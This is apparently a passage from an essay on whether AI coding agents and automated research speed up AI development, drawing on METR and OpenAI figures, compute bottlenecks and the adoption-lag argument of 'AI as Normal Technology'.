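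Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's engineers. If they spend half their time on necessary work other than coding, instant coding can at most double their output. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions, for instance because engineers can change what they work on once coding takes less time.

OpenAI's own figures show that the number of experiments per active researcher has risen since January 2025 and reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's researchers were using its coding agent more by then, but they also had more computing power, so the increase can't be attributed to the agent alone. The company said that computing power and tasks that are hard to automate could limit further gains.

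Staff surveys also provide evidence, but it is weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of such a survey in its February risk report and concluded that the results provided little information about the overall risk, because of problems such as the survey's sample size and framing. It also warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before AI can do all of it.

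A delay puts a laboratory further behind when methods improve faster. If they improve twice as fast, a laboratory seven months behind is at the same disadvantage as one that was fourteen months behind before. Agents shorten the delay for followers too, but leaders can use their strongest models before anyone else can.

Computing power may still limit progress at every laboratory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until a laboratory has enough training compute to use it. Ho thinks such bottlenecks make a runaway acceleration less likely but don't rule it out, partly because agents might find better data or methods that work well without larger training runs.

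### From a released model to the wider economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that progress in AI methods is only the start of a much slower process. In fields such as medicine, safety rules slow it further. They too compare AI with electricity.

The formula for the adoption lag supports their point. Suppose hospitals need another ten years after a model's release to make good use of a technique. The full delay is then 144 months instead of 24, so saving seven months shortens it by about 5%.

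AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, often before its release. This could speed up development of the next models, so the months that shared code and recruits save matter most if transformative AI comes from automated research.
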